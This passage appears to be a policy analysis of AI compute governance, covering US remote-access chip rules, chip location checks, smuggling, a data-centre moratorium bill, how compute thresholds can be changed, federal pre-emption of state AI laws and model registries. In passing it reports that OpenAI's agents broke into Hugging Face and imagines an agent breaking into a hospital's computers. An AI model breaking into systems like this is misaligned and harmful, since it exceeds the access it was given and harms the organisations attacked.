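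The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources as a unified whole. A Chinese company could probably serve customers from several separate sites while staying under the limit at each, but training one model across all of them might make them count as linked.

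The data centre's operator also has duties, even if it didn't import the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their use changes. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If an operator can't or won't say enough about its customers, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign.

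The rule has two large gaps. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks the next video in an app. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. As in the Fable case, it is also unclear whether remote use counts as an export. The department supported a bill to settle the question, but Congress hasn't passed it yet.

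### Identifying customers and locating chips

Sastry and colleagues proposed that cloud providers identify all customers, whatever their nationality, and report very large computing jobs. Officials would then know who was training a powerful model before its release. Biden's 2023 order took a step in this direction by requiring companies to report the location and computing power of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A bipartisan bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), used the same threshold and would have put cloud providers under a new federal office. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

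Today's reporting duties are narrower and mostly concern foreign customers. The January rule, for example, requires exporters to list any remote users from China and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A general reporting duty would be more useful for safety, but it would expose trade secrets to leaks. It would also need a separate provision for developers that own their data centres, since they have no cloud provider to report them.

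The Chip Security Act would deal with smuggling by requiring a way to verify where exported chips are. One method is to send a chip a coded message from a trusted server and time the reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This could expose a chip that had moved from Singapore to Beijing, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be at its declared location.

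### Halting construction

Senator Sanders's moratorium bill targets American data centres. In the U.S. Senate draft, a site qualifies if it can use more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so two of them in one rack would reach the 20-kilowatt threshold. A smaller site would also qualify if its owner used it for AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define.

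Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the industry's wealth. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, create union jobs, and get the consent of local communities. These goals may be worthwhile, but a data centre could meet every local condition and still be used to train a dangerous model.

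The moratorium would leave existing data centres running, so it would slow the growth of computing power without stopping any particular model. The effect could still be large, because Epoch AI has found that the record for the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months. At that pace, a country that stopped building for two years would fall behind by a factor of about 11. To keep companies from building elsewhere, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would cut off most of the world, including American allies.

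### Have the controls worked?

The Horinger data centre is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together match about 81,000 H100s. That is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Electricity isn't the main obstacle. With the same power supply, a Chinese site would still get only about 40% as much computing as one using Nvidia's newest chips. But Huawei makes its own chips and has the strongest reason to use them, so Horinger is weak evidence of how other Chinese companies get theirs.

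Many Chinese AI companies rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, or nearly 15 times the computing power at Horinger. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore.

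Smuggling is harder to measure, but some of the known cases are large. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation and is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips had been found in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

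Chinese developers have kept making progress. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Stanford index that put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, on a ranking based on users' preferences. The gap was 39 points, which means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Heffernan also reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States is about six and a half months ahead in overall capability. Its 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of 13 months, but Chinese companies make up about half of that by distilling American models, which chip controls don't stop.

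This progress doesn't show that chips are unimportant. ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled. Chinese chips have unreliable software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. That preference may weaken. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

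It is too early to see how the remote-access rule has affected Chinese models, but SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud deals delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The result depends heavily on enforcement and on how officials interpret the recommender exemption. The exemption could matter in Johor, where the company that runs the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a popular short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

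### What hardware rules miss

A chip that runs an AI tutor can also run an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, and an export licence doesn't distinguish between the two uses. Hardware rules also affect many companies that will never build a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other work.

The American export rules also don't restrict American developers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were running on chips that OpenAI was allowed to use. The controls are mainly about competition with China, and the government loosens them when it wants sales and tightens them when it worries about security.

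Hardware rules also weaken as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. If a model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, 760 could train an equally capable model in the same time after about four and a half years at the slower rate, or after 14 months at the faster one. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, sometimes only a few chips, so these rules do little to stop someone who has already downloaded the weights.

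### Buying time and information

Defenders of hardware rules accept that the rules will become less effective over time, and think this is a reason to act early. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may one day want to halt the most advanced training and should keep that option open. They could still find most AI chips, because these are in relatively few large data centres and a few factories make the new ones. Once chips have spread to thousands of hidden sites, it may be too late. It may also be too late once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody could prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

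A record of where chips are and who rents them would be useful even if no government ever orders a halt. ChinaTalk calls for cloud providers to identify their customers, partly because the US government can't judge whether its controls work without knowing how much computing power China has. Such a record would also help officials investigate an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

The case for buying time is weaker, because a six-month lead over China makes AI safer only if American developers or officials use it for something like better testing, and the export rules don't require them to. Barnett's plan would also need rival governments to inspect each other's data centres, but the current controls give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that Washington can't influence. If China succeeds, the chip supply will no longer be concentrated enough for American controls to work.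 Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that this is years away, because even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of fast memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

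## Who sets the line, and who may move it?

Most of these rules depend on a number, such as 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, that suits the technology now but may not in three years. If a legislature writes the number into a statute, companies know exactly which threshold applies, but only another statute can change it. If the legislature leaves the number to an agency, it can be revised more quickly, but companies can challenge the new figure in court or quietly lobby the officials who set it.

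In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million operations it could theoretically do per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that figure, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. The Clinton administration had to keep revising the figure to avoid hurting American computer makers. Officials had the power to change the number, but this no longer helped once the unit itself became outdated, and for several years the controls did very little.

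California's legislators tried two ways to keep SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, from becoming outdated. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have included small, efficient models. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have narrowed the bill's coverage as computing prices fell. At $3 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its top speed, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million. If the price halved, the same training would cost about $84 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but not the dollar figure.

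### What American courts allow

A US agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten these steps, and agencies can skip some of them for good cause. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to China.

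A lawsuit may follow. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron deference*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright* in 2024. LawAI explains the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small" motors, and in 2010 the department decided that small meant up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today the court would probably decide for itself which reading was better.

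If Congress regulated "frontier models" without setting a numerical threshold or telling an agency to set one, a developer just above the agency's threshold could make the manufacturers' argument. *Loper Bright* matters much less when Congress expressly orders an agency to define a term.

Even an express order may not be enough under the *major questions doctrine*. When an agency claims power over something of great economic or political importance, courts now look for clear authorisation from Congress. LawAI imagines a law that requires licences for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department's export bureau set the "technical conditions" that define them. The bureau uses a compute threshold. Ten years later, a new kind of AI reaches the same abilities with little compute, so the bureau adds a capability test. A sceptical court could decide that Congress had never clearly approved such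 a large expansion and strike down the test, leaving the bureau with a threshold that no longer works.

Congress could reduce this risk by specifying in the statute what kinds of evidence the agency may use, including capability tests, and what harm the definition should track. A vaguer grant of power might conflict with the *nondelegation doctrine*, which bars Congress from handing over its power to make laws. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect it to revive the doctrine.

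### Four ways to change a threshold

Suppose that training a model that can break into well-defended networks takes 2×10^26 operations today, and that better methods cut this to 2×10^25 within about two years. A small laboratory that has never trained anything above 10^26 operations then builds such a model. The table shows what would happen under two laws and two bills. The last bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, also starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

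| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | Direction | The small laboratory's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | Already above the threshold |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Up or down | Not covered until a new law passes |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Not covered unless Congress amends the law |
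| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Secretary of Energy proposes a change and Congress approves it | Up or down | Not covered until Congress approves a change |

The EU does best here, largely because it started with a threshold ten times lower. If the compute needed fell tenfold again, to 2×10^24, the Commission could lower the threshold through a *delegated act*, a regulation that amends details of a law. The Parliament and the Council would have three months to object and could extend that by another three. The Commission could also designate the one dangerous model without changing the threshold. But the EU's definition shifts as the most advanced models improve, so the laboratory could argue that its model, however dangerous, is no longer among them.

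In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. If the small model appeared in February 2027, the next regular report would be due by January 2028. The legislature might then pass a bill in autumn 2028, which would normally take effect in January 2029, nearly two years after the model appeared. Legislators can also act before the report or ignore its advice. The department is also instructed to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, so it is more likely to recommend raising the threshold than lowering it.

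The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act contradicts itself. It requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set the threshold at the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the text lets the official only "increase" it. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. An increase cannot take effect for 180 days.

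Allowing the official only to raise the threshold has some advantages. The official could not suddenly bring hundreds of small developers under the law, and a court is less likely to object to an agency that can only shrink its own reach. The restriction also suits a law meant for the few leading models, whose training compute keeps growing. However, companies can lobby for an increase, while people worried about small models can only ask for a new law. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the office will be underpowered.

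The bill's emergency orders wouldn't help much with the small laboratory's model, because the Secretary of Commerce can generally issue them only against models above the threshold. The clause that stops the government from using other powers also applies only to models above the threshold. An official who wanted to suspend the small laboratory's model would therefore have to use another power, something like the export-control letter that shut down Fable.

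Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, even one that doesn't use compute, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. That requires both houses and the president's signature, so changing the definition would be about as hard as passing a new law. In return, a definition approved by Congress is very hard to challenge as agency overreach. Congress couldn't copy the European arrangement by letting one house block an agency's change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes are unconstitutional.

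On Kumar and Manning's forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 would roughly triple the number of covered models, and most of the additions would be harmless. Regulators could avoid covering the harmless models by designating models individually, but none of the three American texts allows this.

### Building a model and using one

Whether a rule targets AI models or their uses also affects which government is in charge. A developer sells the same model in every American state, so one state's rule on training can change the product for the whole country. By contrast, a rule on how banks hire in Colorado mostly affects Colorado. This suggests leaving the regulation of models to Congress and the regulation of uses to the states.

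Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried roughly that in June 2026 with a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have pre-empted (overridden) state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said states would keep their laws on use and deployment, laws that apply to everyone, and the right to sue under common law. In return, the draft contained federal versions of the state frontier laws, with independent checks on large developers. It also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, up from $15 million.

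It is hard to say whether the draft would pre-empt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. Trahan's office named it in a Q&A as a law the draft would pre-empt, and Bullock thinks it almost certainly would. But California could make a decent argument for keeping it. The developer has to publish the summary when it offers the product to the public, and the law doesn't limit what data anyone may use. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as training it or deciding whether it is safe enough to release, and publishing a document at launch isn't obviously part of that. But the document is about training, and a company can't write it without knowing what data it used.

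Another Californian law, SB 942, seems to belong on both sides of the line. It requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their AI generates. The number of users depends on deployment, but a developer might build the watermark into the model. Trahan's office expected the draft to partly pre-empt the law.

Courts would probably look at what a law does, not only at its wording. Bullock points out that no existing pre-emption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but judges have often considered a law's effects when interpreting similar phrases. The Supreme Court once held that California couldn't get around a federal law on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of the meat instead, because the ban worked as an order to the slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state couldn't protect a training rule from pre-emption by writing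 it as a ban on deploying models that weren't trained according to the rule.

Many rules about use could fail this test. Idaho and other states require companies that operate chatbots to protect children. Such a rule concerns deployment if a company can comply by checking ages or filtering answers, but a court might decide that it regulates development if the only realistic way to comply is to retrain the model. The answer could change from year to year as filters improve. Bullock also thinks the draft would almost certainly have pre-empted Colorado's law on automated decisions, probably because that law places duties on developers.

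Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group that ran advertisements urging Trahan to oppose pre-emption, concluded that the distinction "breaks down under scrutiny". ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that only developers can fix a biased or dangerous model, and that the evidence of what went wrong is often in their training records. ARI overstates the point, since a deployer can add filters or switch tools. The argument is still awkward for the states, because the better they show that a harm can only be fixed during training, the more likely a court is to decide that their rule regulates development.

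### Should federal law be a ceiling or a floor?

One argument for a single federal rule, made by Bullock, is that Washington can write and enforce detailed technical rules far better than a state government can. For example, xAI complied with California's law by publishing a cursory safety framework. Bullock called the draft federal framework the best yet proposed for frontier AI, but still thought it would do more harm than good as written. It would have stopped states from passing stronger laws on AI development from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater.

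Companies mostly complain about the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That estimate is weak evidence because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on the group's own assumptions. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it.

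States have strongly resisted federal limits on their AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June 2026 against the three-year freeze in the new draft. They expected technology companies to use the clause in court against many kinds of state laws.

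The Trump administration has also tried to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

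When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they dropped the broad line between development and use. Their new clause bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States keep their laws on child safety and on their own purchases of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. According to a press release from her office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

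The narrower clause still has problems. It has no end date, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. It also has no delayed start, and large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, so California's requirement could lapse before the federal one began. One supporter quoted in another release wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

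The clause also makes the one-way threshold worse. It protects every AI developer from state duties in the three areas, including those below 10^26 operations. If hackers stole the small laboratory's model, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a report, and no state could require one either.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would fix much of this. The bill proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it protects people more than the federal law does. A state could then require incident reports from the small laboratory. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

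It isn't clear who would decide which law is more protective, or how. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only when somebody has been hurt, while the federal law requires reports within 72 hours of any serious incident. The state law is faster but covers less. If a court compares the two laws as a whole, either could count as more protective. If it compares them duty by duty, a company can easily obey both by reporting injuries within a day and other serious incidents within three. Comparing each duty separately is better, and Congress should write that into the law. But a federal floor would leave companies with different rules in different states, which they wanted pre-emption to prevent.

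The argument continued at a panel in Washington on 1 December, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Schruers asked for one national standard. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He also objected to a three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports failed this year after the White House opposed it, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

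By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill. They will also hold 30 governorships, so states may well act first.

### Registering models first

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed that governments begin with a national registry of large AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained each model, what data they used, and what the model could do. It would be illegal to sell or use an unregistered model. Officials would know which models existed before deciding which ones needed stricter rules.

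American chemicals law already works a little like this. As LawAI explains, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the chemicals that companies have made in the United States. Any chemical not on the list counts as new, and a company needs the agency's clearance to make it. Under a similar rule for AI, officials would give the most attention to models they don't yet understand, and would relax the rule as they learned more.

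A registry also needs a threshold, or every student project would have to register. But registering takes a developer little effort, so a government could set the threshold low, perhaps at 10^24 operations, and learn about a small laboratory's model long before anyone agreed to regulate it. Over several years, the entries would also show how quickly the compute needed for a given ability was falling, and an agency would need that evidence to defend a new threshold in court.

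The registry would have to be very secure, since foreign spies would want to read it, and it would miss developers who didn't register. The nearest existing rule is the EU's requirement to notify the Commission about models above 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act's public registry would list large developers instead of models, so the small laboratory wouldn't appear in it. Even if Congress added a registry of models, the bill would give an official who found a dangerous model below 10^26 operations no power to lower the threshold.
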